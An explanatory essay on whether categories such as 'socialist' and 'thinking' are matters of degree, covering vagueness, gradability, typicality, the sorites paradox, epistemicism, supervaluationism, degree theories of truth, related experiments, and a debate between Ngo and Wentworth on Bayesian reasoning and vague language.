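# Graded and binary concepts: whether categories such as "socialist" and "thinking" are matters of degree

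## What "a matter of degree" can mean

A binary category is one that each thing either belongs to or does not, with no degrees of membership. People treat many categories this way when they ask whether a country is a democracy, or whether an animal is conscious, and expect a yes or a no. But the things they are sorting often differ by small steps, so people often respond to a dispute over a label by saying that it is a matter of degree. Several fields have studied what this could mean. Philosophers have worried about small steps since antiquity, when Eubulides asked how grains could ever make a heap if one more grain never makes the difference. He is usually credited with this puzzle, the sorites paradox, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). Linguists study words such as "tall" that allow comparison, and psychologists study why people consider a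 robin a better example of a bird than a penguin.

Suppose two voters disagree about whether Ana, a politician, is a socialist. She wants the state to own the railways, the power stations and the banks, would tax the rich somewhat more, and has shown mild interest in giving employees a say in running their firms. A friend tells the voters that it is a matter of degree. The friend may mean that Ana is an unclear case, someone the word neither plainly fits nor plainly fails to fit. Or the friend may be comparing her with other politicians and mean that she is more socialist than her party's leader. The friend could also mean that Ana is an unusual sort of socialist, or that she is a socialist about ownership but not about much else. Or the friend may never have read her programme and mean only that she is probably a socialist.

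In the other dispute, two colleagues watch a chatbot solve a scheduling puzzle and argue about whether it thinks. "It's a matter of degree" could mean the same range of things here. The chatbot could be a borderline thinker. It could think less than a person and more than a pocket calculator, or be a thinker but a poor example of one. It could have some of the abilities that go with thinking and lack others. Or the speaker could be unsure how the machine works and put the chance that it thinks at one in three. Evidence that bears on one of these readings may be irrelevant to another. For example, a close look at the machine's workings could change the speaker's estimate a lot without making the word "think" any clearer.

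### Five notions under one phrase

A word is vague when it has borderline cases and no evident sharp boundary. A borderline case is one to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows the relevant facts. In the stock example, everyone can agree that a man is 1.8 metres tall and still not know whether to call him tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates the need to know the facts with a boy who looks as if he might be obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index and, if that leaves doubt, try a weight-for-height chart. He is an "absolute" borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry could settle the matter, and the doubt then seems to come from the concept of obesity rather than from a shortage of tests.

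The definition includes "no evident sharp boundary" because a category can have a middle group without being vague. Van Rooij (2011), in *Vagueness and linguistics*, asks what would be vague about a clear three-way division. If an examiner passes everyone with 50 marks or more, gives a resit to those with 40 to 49, and fails the rest, there is a middle group, but it is clear who is in it. With "tall", the edges of the middle group are as blurred as a single line between "tall" and "not tall" would be.

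Vagueness in this sense differs from breadth, although in everyday English a "vague" answer is often just an unspecific one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases. Vagueness also remains after speakers fix a standard of comparison. "Tall for an eighteenth-century French man" still has borderline cases, and "socialist by American standards" presumably does too, even if the added phrase settles some disagreements about Ana.

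A word is gradable if it can be used with "more", "very" or "how", and so orders things along a scale. In *Vague Comparisons*, Constantinescu (2016) contrasts "tall" and "good", which have comparative forms, with "bachelor", "square", "geographical" and "hand-made", which don't, since no one is more bachelor than anyone else. Gradability is easy to confuse with vagueness because many gradable words are also vague. It can be unclear whether someone counts as tall, but Constantinescu notes that "taller than" is precise. Measurement problems aside, there is always an answer in principle as to which of two people is taller or whether they are the same height.

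Other words allow comparisons of degree or have a vague boundary, but not both. Geometers can describe a 30-degree angle as more acute than a 60-degree one, but the boundary of "acute" is exact, since an angle of 89.9 degrees is acute and an angle of 90 is not. This holds for angles in geometry. Van Rooij observes that people who apply mathematical terms to visible objects have to allow a margin of error, so a carpenter's "right angle" is looser than a geometer's. "Chair" has a vague boundary but doesn't allow comparisons of degree. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness*, counts it among the classic vague nouns, and a tree stump with a low back carved into it would be a doubtful case. But "this stump is more chair than that one" is hardly English. People do say that something is more a chair than a stool, but that compares how well two nouns suit one object, not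 how well two objects qualify as chairs.

Typicality is how good an example of a category people judge something to be, and psychologists have measured it in many experiments. It differs from degree of membership, which the psychologist Hampton measures separately on a scale from 0 for clear non-members to 1 for clear members. A penguin is a much less typical bird than a robin but, as van Rooij remarks, it is not less of a bird, and both score 1 on Hampton's scale. Typicality is not closely tied to vagueness either. Van Rooij gives the example of "grandmother", which brings a typical figure to mind but isn't vague for that reason. He also cites "tall", which is as vague as any word but presumably has no typical representative, because there is no natural upper limit to how tall things can be.

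Researchers disagree about how separate typicality and degree of membership are. The psychologists Osherson and Smith, and the linguists Kamp and Partee, took them to reflect different aspects of concepts. Hampton argues that both derive from a single judgment of similarity, and that greater similarity keeps raising typicality after membership has reached its maximum. On either view, the two measures can differ for the same animal. Likewise, a voter who calls Ana an odd sort of socialist is not necessarily saying that she is near the edge of the category.

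A category is multidimensional when its application depends on several features that can vary independently. "Clever" is multidimensional, whereas "tall" depends only on height. Van Rooij notes that someone can be a borderline case of "clever" because they do well in some respects and badly in others. The philosopher William Alston called vagueness along a single dimension "degree vagueness" and vagueness that comes from having several dimensions "combinatorial vagueness". *Combining Vagueness Detection with Deep Learning to Identify Fake News* (2021) uses these terms in a typology of vague expressions for software, with "tall" and "old" as examples of the first and "intelligent" and "good" as examples of the second. It also predicts that competent speakers will disagree more as the number of dimensions grows.

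In a multidimensional word, at least two things can be unsettled besides the threshold, the point on a scale where the label begins to apply. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, identifies these as which qualities matter and how to combine them. Constantinescu gives an example of the first. It may be indeterminate whether attending mass is a condition of being religious, or whether generosity counts towards being nice. If it is indeterminate whether generosity counts, and people are lined up from the meanest to the most generous, borderline cases of "nice" will appear along the whole line, not just in the middle. The same could happen with politicians ordered by their enthusiasm for worker control, if it is unclear whether worker control is part of socialism at all.

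A word can require several features without being vague, though. A square needs four equal sides and four right angles, and these features can occur separately: a rhombus can have the sides without the angles, and an oblong has the angles without the sides. Yet no figure in geometry is a borderline square, and Constantinescu lists "square" among the words that don't allow comparison.

The remaining sense is credence, a person's confidence that a statement is true, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. If someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a hand, an onlooker's credence in heads should be 0.5, even though the coin is definitely either heads or tails and lifting the hand would show which. Égré makes a similar point with the phrase "two or four or six", which has exact truth conditions but leaves a listener unsure which number is right. Looking more closely would not settle whether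 the man of 1.8 metres is tall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question is determinate in a case like the coin's, but the means of answering it are incomplete, whereas in an absolute borderline case the question itself is incomplete.

Philosophers known as epistemicists reject that last description. They hold that "tall" does have an exact boundary, which nobody can discover, so vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Measuring someone's height would not remove it. In practice, the two sorts of doubt also occur together. Égré describes the judgment that a woman called Safia is tall as typically involving uncertainty about both her height and the threshold. Similarly, a voter who has only skimmed Ana's programme is unsure both what it says and where the threshold for "socialist" lies. Reading the rest would remove the first doubt but might leave the second.

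### The property, the word and the purpose

Even after a speaker has picked one of the five notions, the question "Is it a matter of degree?" can be about a property, a word, or a choice of how to describe something.

When applied to a property, "a matter of degree" means that the property can be present to a greater or lesser extent, as height can. According to Constantinescu, it makes sense to ask which of two things has more of a property only if the property can occur to differing degrees. Whether thinking comes in degrees is a question about minds and machines, which a survey of English usage would not settle.

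Whether a word expresses degrees is a separate question from whether the underlying property has them. Age has degrees, but a woman of sixty is not more "of voting age" than her grandson of nineteen. "More socialist than" is ordinary English. So is "thinks more than", but it usually means thinking more often or for longer, which is not what the two colleagues were arguing about. Even when a property has degrees, truth doesn't have to. If one person is younger than another, "she is young" doesn't have to be truer of the first than of the second. As *Tolerance and degrees of truth* (2022) puts it, "Degrees of youth don't have to be degrees of truth." Linguists can explain comparative sentences using degrees of age, or comparisons within groups of people, without adding any values between true and false.

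Whether a scale or a label is more useful depends on the purpose. Body mass index, for example, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and by the test that the boy's mother uses, anyone above 30 is obese. A man 1.80 metres tall scores 29.9 at 97 kilograms and 30.2 at 98, so a difference of one kilogram changes whether he is classed as obese. A doctor who follows him over a year will want the figures, but a clinic that has to decide whom to refer to a specialist needs a cutoff somewhere.

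Where to draw a boundary depends partly on its consequences. Égré describes software that sorts images into two classes. It computes the probability that an image belongs to a class, then uses a threshold to choose the label, and where the threshold is set depends partly on how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Something similar holds when people make a vague word more precise. They cannot defend the new boundary as the one the word had all along, so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others judge it by how simple and fruitful it is and how much existing usage it preserves. The best balance sometimes moves a few formerly clear cases to the other side. More precision is not always an improvement. Van Rooij mentions that a person's height, measured in too much detail, changes from day to day, and that very specific information can take a listener more effort to analyse.

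Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A coin lands either heads or tails, but someone betting on it does better with a probability than with a flat guess. For legal purposes, a ministry might need a yes-or-no rule about which machines count as thinking, but that would not be evidence that thinking is all or nothing. Someone who showed that every ability involved in thinking comes in degrees would still have to argue that people should give up the label.

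### Three politicians

Ana has two colleagues, Ben and Cara, who are also invented. Suppose we score each of the three from 0 to 10 on how strongly they support three policies: public ownership (the state owning more of the economy), redistribution (using taxes and benefits to even out incomes) and worker control (giving employees more say in running their firms).

| | Public ownership | Redistribution | Worker control |
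|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The scores are exact by stipulation, so anyone who can see the table knows how much each politician supports each policy. From most to least supportive, the politicians are Ana, Cara and Ben on public ownership; Ben, Ana and Cara on redistribution; and Cara, Ben and Ana on worker control. Combining these orders into a single ranking is a separate problem.

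Voters who can see the table can still disagree in more than one way about who is a socialist. Two voters might agree that only public ownership counts, but set the threshold at 5 and 8 respectively. They will then agree about Ana and Ben but disagree about Cara. Another two might both require a score of at least 8, but one looks at ownership and the other at redistribution. The first will call Ana a socialist but not Ben, and the second will call Ben a socialist but not Ana. A voter who has lost the table and guesses that Cara is probably a socialist may not disagree with anyone about the policy or the threshold. If she has already decided on both, she only needs to look up Cara's score.

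## Vagueness and degrees of truth

One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not make a heap, then neither do two, and if two do not, then neither do three. Someone who accepts every premise of this kind, up to "if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then neither do a million", has to conclude that a million grains do not make a heap. This is the sorites paradox, named after *soros*, the Greek word for heap. Each step uses only modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument works equally well in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain is a heap too.

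The same thing happens with "socialist". Suppose someone draws up a list of a hundred small measures that socialists tend to favour, such as a state-owned ferry company or a staff seat on the boards of large firms. A line of 101 politicians forms. Politician 100 supports all hundred measures, politician 99 supports all but the last on the list, and so on down to politician 0, who supports none of them and would sell everything the state owns. In other respects they are alike. The argument then goes:

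- Politician 100 is a socialist.
- If politician 100 is a socialist, then so is politician 99.
- If politician 99 is a socialist, then so is politician 98.
- (Ninety-seven more premises of the same form.)
- If politician 1 is a socialist, then so is politician 0.
- Therefore, politician 0 is a socialist.

The opening premise is true if anyone is a socialist, and the conclusion is plainly false, so the premises left to question are the hundred conditionals. Each concerns two politicians who disagree about one minor measure, such as the ferries, and anyone who denies it seems to be claiming that this measure separates socialists from everyone else. Philosophers call a word "tolerant" if a small enough change never affects whether it applies, and "socialist" certainly looks tolerant. The fixed list matters because it puts the politicians in order along one dimension, as a sorites series requires.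 Ana, Ben and Cara, who each lead on a different policy, don't form such a series until someone decides how to weigh the policies.

A shorter version replaces the hundred conditionals with one general premise: for any number n, if politician n is a socialist, then so is politician n − 1. This makes it easier to see why the paradox is hard to escape. If the premise is false, by ordinary logic there is some n for which politician n is a socialist and politician n − 1 is not. So it seems that we must draw a line somewhere in the series, even though it also seems that we must not.

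Frege and Russell thought that logic applied only to a precise, ideal language, and Peter Unger once held that vague words apply to nothing at all. But most people who work on the sorites paradox think that the argument contains a mistake and try to find it. In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) describes three attempts as the most prominent: the epistemic view, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth.

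### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists think that one of the hundred conditionals is false. Suppose the line falls between politicians 47 and 46. Then "if politician 47 is a socialist, so is politician 46" is false, the other ninety-nine conditionals are true, and the argument fails because it has a false premise. "Politician 50 is a socialist" is true in the same way as "politician 100 is a socialist", but nobody can know that politician 50 is a socialist. On this view, logic needs no changes, and every statement is either true or false.

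The philosopher Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, explains the ignorance by what he calls a margin for error. Burnett and Sutton (2020), in *Vagueness and Natural Language Semantics*, illustrate it with someone who believes, correctly, that the cutoff for "tall" is 186 centimetres. If people had used the word slightly differently, so that the cutoff was 187, she would still have believed that it was 186. She is therefore right by luck, and so does not know where the cutoff is. People do know that politician 100 is a socialist, because that would still be true if the meaning of the word shifted slightly.

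This view has to explain what put the line where it is. Mahtani compares "tall" with the height requirement for a basketball team. If a coach has set a minimum of 183 centimetres and told nobody, there is a fact that the players don't know. No one has done anything similar for "tall". Williamson answers that a word's meaning depends on how all its speakers are disposed to use it, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out, and he compares the position of the line to the weather in the distant future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if nobody could recognise the function that maps usage to boundaries, the function is unknowable as well as unknown, and the view explains one mystery by introducing two more.

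Epistemicists can reply that critics overestimate how much of a word's meaning comes from deliberate decisions. I think this partly weakens the complaint, but it doesn't explain why usage should settle on 47 rather than 48. The view has no logical flaw, but it requires that one very surprising belief.

### Many lines, none of them special

Supervaluationists hold that a vague word has no single correct boundary. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) treats vagueness as "deficiency of meaning" and illustrates this with an invented word. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15, and not nice if it is less than 13. These rules leave 14 undecided. Knowing more arithmetic would not help, but a speaker could add a rule that settles 14 either way without contradicting the existing rules. Fine thinks that the meanings of "bald" and "red" are incomplete in much the same way. A sentence that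 contains such a word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

Suppose there are only three acceptable ways to make "socialist" precise: a politician must support at least 40, 50, or 60 of the measures. "Politician 70 is a socialist" is true because politician 70 meets all three thresholds, and "politician 30 is a socialist" is false because politician 30 meets none. Politician 50 meets the first two thresholds but not the third, so "politician 50 is a socialist" is neither true nor false. Yet "politician 50 either is or is not a socialist" is true because it holds at every threshold, and "politician 50 is and is not a socialist" is false because it fails at every threshold.

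Ninety-seven of the hundred conditionals are true on all three lines. The other three, from 60 to 59, from 50 to 49 and from 40 to 39, are each false on one line and true on the other two. They are neither true nor false, so not all of the long argument's premises are true, although none is false. The general premise, "for any n, if politician n is a socialist, then so is politician n − 1", is false on every acceptable line, and therefore false, because each line separates some politician from the next.

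It follows that "some politician in the line is a socialist and the next one is not" is true, which seems to bring back the hidden boundary. Fine replies that each way of drawing the boundary makes the statement true because of a different politician, so it is not true of any particular politician that he is the last socialist. He compares the ambiguous sentence "John went to the bank". If John went to the river and not to the money bank, the sentence is true on one meaning and false on the other, but "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both. Burnett and Sutton quote another example from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. It may be unclear whether a library book belongs under philosophy of language or philosophy of logic, but it would clearly belong in a joint section for the two.

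This view requires that "there is a last socialist" can be true when no one in particular is the last socialist, which critics find evasive. It also conflicts with ordinary logic once the language contains the word "definitely". If a statement is true on every acceptable line, it is definitely true, so "definitely A" follows from "A". Ordinary logic then lets us conclude "if A, then definitely A". But "if politician 50 is a socialist, then he is definitely a socialist" is not true. Fine himself has since proposed a different approach to vagueness.

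### Truth in hundredths

Degree theorists reject the assumption that truth is all or nothing. The logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed systems with more than two truth values in the 1920s. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, to which things belong to some degree between 0 and 1, and in 1969 Joseph Goguen built a logic on them. Dubois, Esteva and colleagues write in *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization* that Zadeh wanted a way for computers to represent everyday words and was not trying to contribute to the philosophy of vagueness. Philosophers took up the idea because it suits the sorites well. As we move along the line, "this politician is a socialist" can become gradually less true.

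A theory of this kind needs rules for compound sentences. The usual rules are truth-functional, meaning that a compound sentence's degree of truth depends only on the degrees of its parts. The last column gives an example in which A is true to degree 0.7 and B to degree 0.4.

| Sentence | Degree of truth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 − A | 0.3 |
| A and B | the smaller of A and B | 0.4 |
| A or B | the larger of A and B | 0.7 |
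| if A then B (Łukasiewicz) | 1 if A is no truer than B; otherwise 1 − A + B | 0.7 |

When every part of a sentence has degree 0 or 1, these rules give the same results as ordinary logic. Under the rule for "if", a conditional is fully true when its second half is at least as true as its first. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between the two.

Suppose that "politician 100 is a socialist" is true to degree 1, "politician 99 is a socialist" to degree 0.99, and so on down to 0 for politician 0. "Politician 50 is a socialist" is then half true. The consequent of each conditional is 0.01 less true than its antecedent, so each conditional is true to degree 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. Conversely, if A is true to at least degree x, and "if A then B" is true to at least degree 0.99, then B is true to at least degree x − 0.01. Over a chain of such inferences these small losses add up,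 so the guaranteed truth of the conclusion is 0.99 after one step, 0.90 after ten, 0.50 after fifty, and 0 after a hundred.

This diagnosis is attractive because it explains why the premises are tempting: they are very nearly true. Degree theorists disagree about whether to call the argument invalid or blame its premises. Machina (1976), in *Truth, belief, and vagueness*, suggested that in a valid argument the conclusion is never less true than the least true premise. By that standard the argument is invalid, because its least true premise has degree 0.99 and its conclusion has degree 0. If validity requires only that fully true premises lead to a fully true conclusion, the argument is valid, but its conditionals are not fully true. N. J. J. Smith, who defended degrees of truth in a 2008 book, defines validity in a third way that keeps classical logic, and he blames the premises.

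### "Red and not red"

Fine raised an objection in 1975 that still troubles these theories. If a blob of colour is on the border between red and pink, "the blob is red" and "the blob is pink" might each have degree 0.5. By the rule for "and", "the blob is red and pink" then has degree 0.5 as well. But nothing can be both, since pink begins where red stops, so Fine concludes that the sentence is false. "The blob is red and not red" also gets degree 0.5, and he thinks it is surely false too.

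The degrees of truth of two sentences don't always determine the degree of truth of the sentence that joins them with "and". Suppose a blob is on the border between red and pink and is also borderline small, so that "the blob is red", "the blob is pink" and "the blob is small" are each true to degree 0.5. "The blob is red and small" should be as unclear as its parts, but "the blob is red and pink" should be false, because red and pink exclude each other. Fine calls such links between borderline statements penumbral connections. Anyone who makes "red" more precise has to adjust "pink" too, but can leave "small" alone.

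Edgington has a version of the objection that does not involve a contradiction, and it also applies to the line of politicians. "Politician 40 is a socialist" has degree 0.4, and "politician 50 is not a socialist" has degree 0.5. So "politician 40 is a socialist and politician 50 is not" has degree 0.4. That is far too high, because politician 50 supports everything politician 40 supports and ten more measures.

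One response is to change the rule for "and". Dubois and colleagues describe an alternative from Łukasiewicz's logic, which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with 0 as the minimum. "Red and not red" then gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, as Fine wanted. But "red and red" also gets 0, when it should be exactly as true as "red". No rule that uses only the two degrees can get all these cases right.

Edgington gives up truth-functionality. She assigns sentences numbers from 0 to 1, called verities, that obey the rules of probability. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if A were clearly true. If the blob were clearly red, "the blob is not red" would have verity 0, so "red and not red" gets 0.5 × 0 = 0. The table compares the three rules for a blob that is borderline red and, independently, borderline small.

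| | Smaller of the two | Sum minus 1 | Edgington |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and red | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| red and not red | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| red and small | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Her rule also gives the awkward conjunction about the politicians a verity of 0, because if politician 50 were clearly not a socialist, politician 40 would clearly not be one either. In the sorites, "politician n is a socialist and politician n − 1 is not" has verity 0.01 for each n, so each conditional has verity 0.99. But these hundred possibilities exclude one another, so their verities add up, and "there is a last socialist in the line" has verity 1. Edgington is therefore close to the supervaluationists on this point and has to defend the same odd result.

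Edgington's critics have concentrated on the 0.25. Burnett and Sutton describe Danny, who is borderline tall and borderline old, and ask whether it is really only half as true that he is tall and old as that he is tall. With five independent borderline features the figure drops to about 0.03, yet many people would say that Danny is just as borderline as before. This is a real problem for her account, though arguably a smaller one than giving a positive value to something impossible. Edgington takes verities to measure closeness to clear truth and holds that every statement is still either true or false, so the most successful repair of the degree theory is not, strictly speaking, a theory of degrees of truth.

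Another response is to deny that borderline contradictions are obviously false. In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier (2011) showed 76 students in Canada a picture of five crime suspects of different heights and asked them to mark four sentences about each suspect "true", "false" or "can't tell". The students disagreed most about the suspect who was 5 feet 11 inches (180 centimetres) tall. 44.7% marked "tall and not tall" as true and 40.8% marked it as false, while 53.9% accepted that he was "neither tall nor not tall". Over half of the students who accepted "neither tall nor not tall" also accepted "tall and not tall".

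These answers are awkward for all three theories. Epistemicists would expect people who cannot know the answer to say so, but only 9.2% chose "can't tell" for "he is tall". A referee suggested that students may avoid that option because it feels like giving up. Supervaluationists count "tall and not tall" as false, but some students accepted it. In fuzzy logic a conjunction can never be truer than its parts, yet about a third of the students who accepted "tall and not tall" had marked both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" as false. Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that people switch between a strict reading of "tall", on which a man must count as tall on every acceptable way of drawing the line, and a loose reading, on which one such way is enough. They think listeners choose the loose reading to make sense of "tall and not tall", since nobody could be both on the strict one.

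Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, used a scale of agreement from 1 to 7, which gives a better test of half-truths. He showed 149 students in North Carolina seven pairs of a circle and a square, with the circle closer to the square in each successive pair. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, such as "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square". Average agreement was low at both ends and reached 4.1 for the third pair, close to the midpoint of 4. This average is weaker support for fuzzy logic than it appears, because students disagreed about which pair was the most borderline. The students' highest individual ratings averaged 5.3, and the most common was 7, full agreement. Only 14 students gave every pair the lowest rating, as we would expect from someone who thinks contradictions are never even slightly true.

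A degree theorist could say that a 7 expresses full confidence that the sentence is half true. Ripley allows this, but points out that the theorist would then have to say what sort of scale could detect half-truths. Burnett and Sutton also report a technical repair, proposed by Alxatib and colleagues, that rescales "and" by the highest and lowest values a conjunction could have. A contradiction's value can't exceed 0.5, so a contradiction that reaches 0.5 counts as fully true. But the conjunction about politicians 40 and 50 keeps its value of 0.4, since each half could in principle have had any value.

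Ripley thinks the best explanations are that the standard for "near" shifts while people evaluate the sentence, so that they never really accept a contradiction, or that borderline contradictions are true. Égré has modelled similar answers by assuming that people perceive magnitudes noisily and shift their criterion for applying the word. On balance, the experiments weaken Fine's appeal to what is obvious about "red and not red", but they do not support the fuzzy rules, which predict half-hearted agreement where many people agree completely. They also do not bear on Edgington's objection, because neither study tested a sentence like the one with two politicians.

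### Where the borderline cases begin

Anyone who replaces one sharp line with a zone of borderline cases has to say where the zone starts. In the small supervaluationist example, it starts abruptly between politician 60, who is definitely a socialist, and politician 59, who is not definitely one. Yet "definitely a socialist" seems as vague as "socialist". Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Fine imagines Herbert, a borderline case of a bald man, and his friend James, who has slightly fewer hairs and may be a borderline case of a borderline case.

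Degree theorists face the same problem at both ends of their scale. The example above unrealistically made only politician 100 fully a socialist. Suppose instead that the statement is fully true from politician 80 upwards, fully false from 20 downwards, and declines evenly in between. Then there is a sharp line between 80 and 79, where the statement stops being fully true. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury thought that infinitely many exact degrees made matters worse: "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers degree theorists an analogy in reply. A straight line is a bad model of a circle, and so is a triangle, but polygons with more and more sides get closer. However, the sides of these polygons are still straight.

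Fine lets the notion of an acceptable line be vague too. If it is unclear whether 61 is an acceptable threshold, then it is unclear whether politician 60 is definitely a socialist. The same question can then arise about the vaguer notion, and so on up a hierarchy. Williamson needs no such hierarchy, because he explains "definitely" in terms of what people can know, and people do not always know whether they know something. Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright and Diana Raffman, doubt that higher-order vagueness exists. Raffman observes that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness answer that people seldom repeat "know" either, although "she knows that she knows" makes sense.

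A related objection is that usage does not seem to fix exact degrees of truth. If a theorist says that "politician 63 is a socialist" is true to degree 0.63, the way English speakers use "socialist" seems no more able to settle that the degree is 0.63 rather than 0.64 than to fix a sharp line between socialists and everyone else. Epistemicists admit that their one sharp line is a surprising discovery about language. A degree theorist who takes the second decimal place literally must defend a hundred such lines, one between each degree and the next.

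Dubois and colleagues reply that the numbers are only a convenient way to represent an ordering. That removes the arbitrariness, but it also makes some of the theory's results meaningless. Squaring every degree keeps the politicians in the same order and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The rules for "and" and "or" still work, since they only pick the smaller or larger value. But politician 50 drops from 0.5 to 0.25, so "politician 50 is not a socialist" rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and "politician 50 is and is not a socialist" falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If only the order is real, these differences mean nothing, and neither does the exact 0.99 of each conditional. Smith takes an intermediate position, allowing many acceptable assignments of degrees, none of them uniquely correct, much as supervaluationists allow many acceptable lines.

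Even ranking cases by degree can be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue and brightness, where there may be no answer to which is redder. But if degrees of truth are numbers, "this is red" must be at least as true of one patch as of the other. The line of politicians avoids this problem only because each one supports everything the next one supports.

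Smooth degrees of truth also don't settle when people should use the word "socialist". Suppose someone walks down the line of politicians and, at each one, has to say "socialist" or "not socialist", or decline to answer. Even if the label becomes less true gradually, she must stop saying "socialist" at some point. If there is an exact point at which she ought to stop, there is a sharp boundary again. If the correctness of her answer is itself a matter of degree, we still have to settle how correct an answer must be for her to give it.

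### Vague words without degrees of truth

These difficulties do not prove that truth has no degrees. They do show that degrees of truth are an additional theory about vague words, and that rival theories account for the same borderline cases. Epistemicists and supervaluationists both accept that politician 50 is a borderline socialist, but epistemicists hold that the statement "he is a socialist" is either true or false, while supervaluationists hold that it is neither. A word can therefore be vague even if no statement is ever partly true, so inferring "it is partly true that this man is a socialist" from "there are borderline socialists" requires a further argument.

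Borderline cases also do not show that a category is graded. The word "chair" has borderline cases but does not order things along a scale. Even Dubois and colleagues, who are sympathetic to fuzzy sets, note that borderline cases do not presuppose intermediate degrees.

The inference also fails in the other direction. An epistemicist can say that politician 60 is more socialist than politician 40, since he supports twenty more of the measures, and still hold that an exact line separates socialists from everyone else. Someone who claims that a category is graded therefore has to show that its members, or the candidates for membership, have more or less of something, and say what that something is. Neither the existence of unclear cases nor a solution to the sorites paradox would show this.

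## Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

Given the problems with degrees of truth, perhaps ordinary probability can replace them. Someone who hesitates over politician 50 would then be unsure whether he is a socialist in the same way that she might be unsure whether it will rain. Some statisticians have long preferred this approach. *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases* (Lawry, 2014) illustrates their complaint about degrees of truth with a witness who says that a robber "is short" to degree 0.6. It is unclear what a police officer could infer from that number, whereas if it were a probability, the officer would at least know which rules apply to it.

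### Two people at 0.5

Suppose Dora knows that a politician is number 50 in the line. Emil knows only that the politician is either number 100 or number 0, and that a fair coin decided which. If asked how far they agree that the politician is a socialist, both might answer 0.5.

A journalist who is right 80% of the time now reports that the politician is number 100, not number 0. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a credence, Emil's rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. When he reads the politician's programme, his credence will go to 1 or 0. Dora stays at 0.5 because she already knows the programme, so she knows the journalist is wrong. She was certain from the start that the politician supports exactly fifty of the hundred measures, a possibility that Emil had ruled out.

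The word "likely" fits Emil's state better than Dora's. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, imagines soldiers marching past in order of height, tallest first. An onlooker grows less confident that each new soldier is tall, but it would be odd for her to call him less likely to be tall. She could reasonably call him less likely to be over 5 feet 10 inches, because that is a further fact she could check.

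### Ngo and Wentworth

Bayesians hold that an ideal reasoner gives every statement a credence, keeps the credences consistent with the laws of probability, and revises them as Emil did. In "Why I'm not a Bayesian" (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to the Bayesian assumption that each statement is either true or false. He thinks idealised reasoning needs truth values in between, for several reasons. Words such as "large" and "happy" are vague. "The shop is 500 metres away" can be roughly true but strictly false. If the only water in the fridge is inside an aubergine, "There is water in the fridge" is true in one sense but false in the sense that matters to someone thirsty. Some sentences are also closer to nonsense than others. Ngo admits that a single scale from 0 to 1 may be too simple, and he does not adopt fuzzy logic wholesale.

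His larger complaint is about science. Newtonian mechanics is not exactly true, and neither is general relativity, which conflicts with quantum mechanics. Yet Newton's theory is closer to the truth than Aristotle's, and general relativity is closer still. If a Bayesian can only divide her confidence among hypotheses of which exactly one is true, she has no good way to express these differences. Ngo therefore thinks Bayesianism suits a special case, in which someone has already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and one of them is right.

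John Wentworth, another AI researcher, replied that describing each example with a number between true and false leaves out the interesting part. The error in "500 metres" is a distance, so the useful question is how many metres off the statement is. In the fridge example, a listener wants to know which meaning the speaker had in mind, and she can't learn that from "0.5 true".

Ngo replied with the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years. The friend may never have considered whether "extinct" covers descendants whom genetic engineering has turned into a different species, or people who have uploaded their minds to computers. If so, there may be no fact about whether he meant to include them. Wentworth would represent the meaning of the sentence as a latent variable, a quantity in the listener's model that she infers but never observes directly. She can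 remain uncertain about it even if she knows the entire physical state of the world, including her friend's brain. Wentworth compares this to the temperature of a gas in a standard statistical model. The speeds of all the particles determine the temperature very closely, but a little uncertainty always remains because the number of particles is finite.

Ngo returned to the exchange a year later, unpersuaded. He argued that vagueness, unlike uncertainty, does not obey the laws of probability. Suppose Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of 0.8. All points on a sphere's surface are certainly equally far from its centre, so he must also give a credence of at least 0.8 to "all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre". But that claim is false, because the Earth has mountains.

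Wentworth can answer this argument by letting the meaning of "sphere" vary in both premises. Suppose the word has a loose meaning with probability 0.8 and a strict one with probability 0.2. On the loose meaning, the Earth is a sphere, but a sphere's surface points need not be exactly equidistant from its centre. On the strict meaning, they must be, but the Earth is not a sphere. No meaning makes both premises true, so the conclusion can have probability 0 without inconsistency. Ngo expected clever replies of this kind and thought they would miss the core issue. He thinks uncertainty arises within a fixed language, whereas vagueness involves a choice between languages, but he has not yet formalized this idea.

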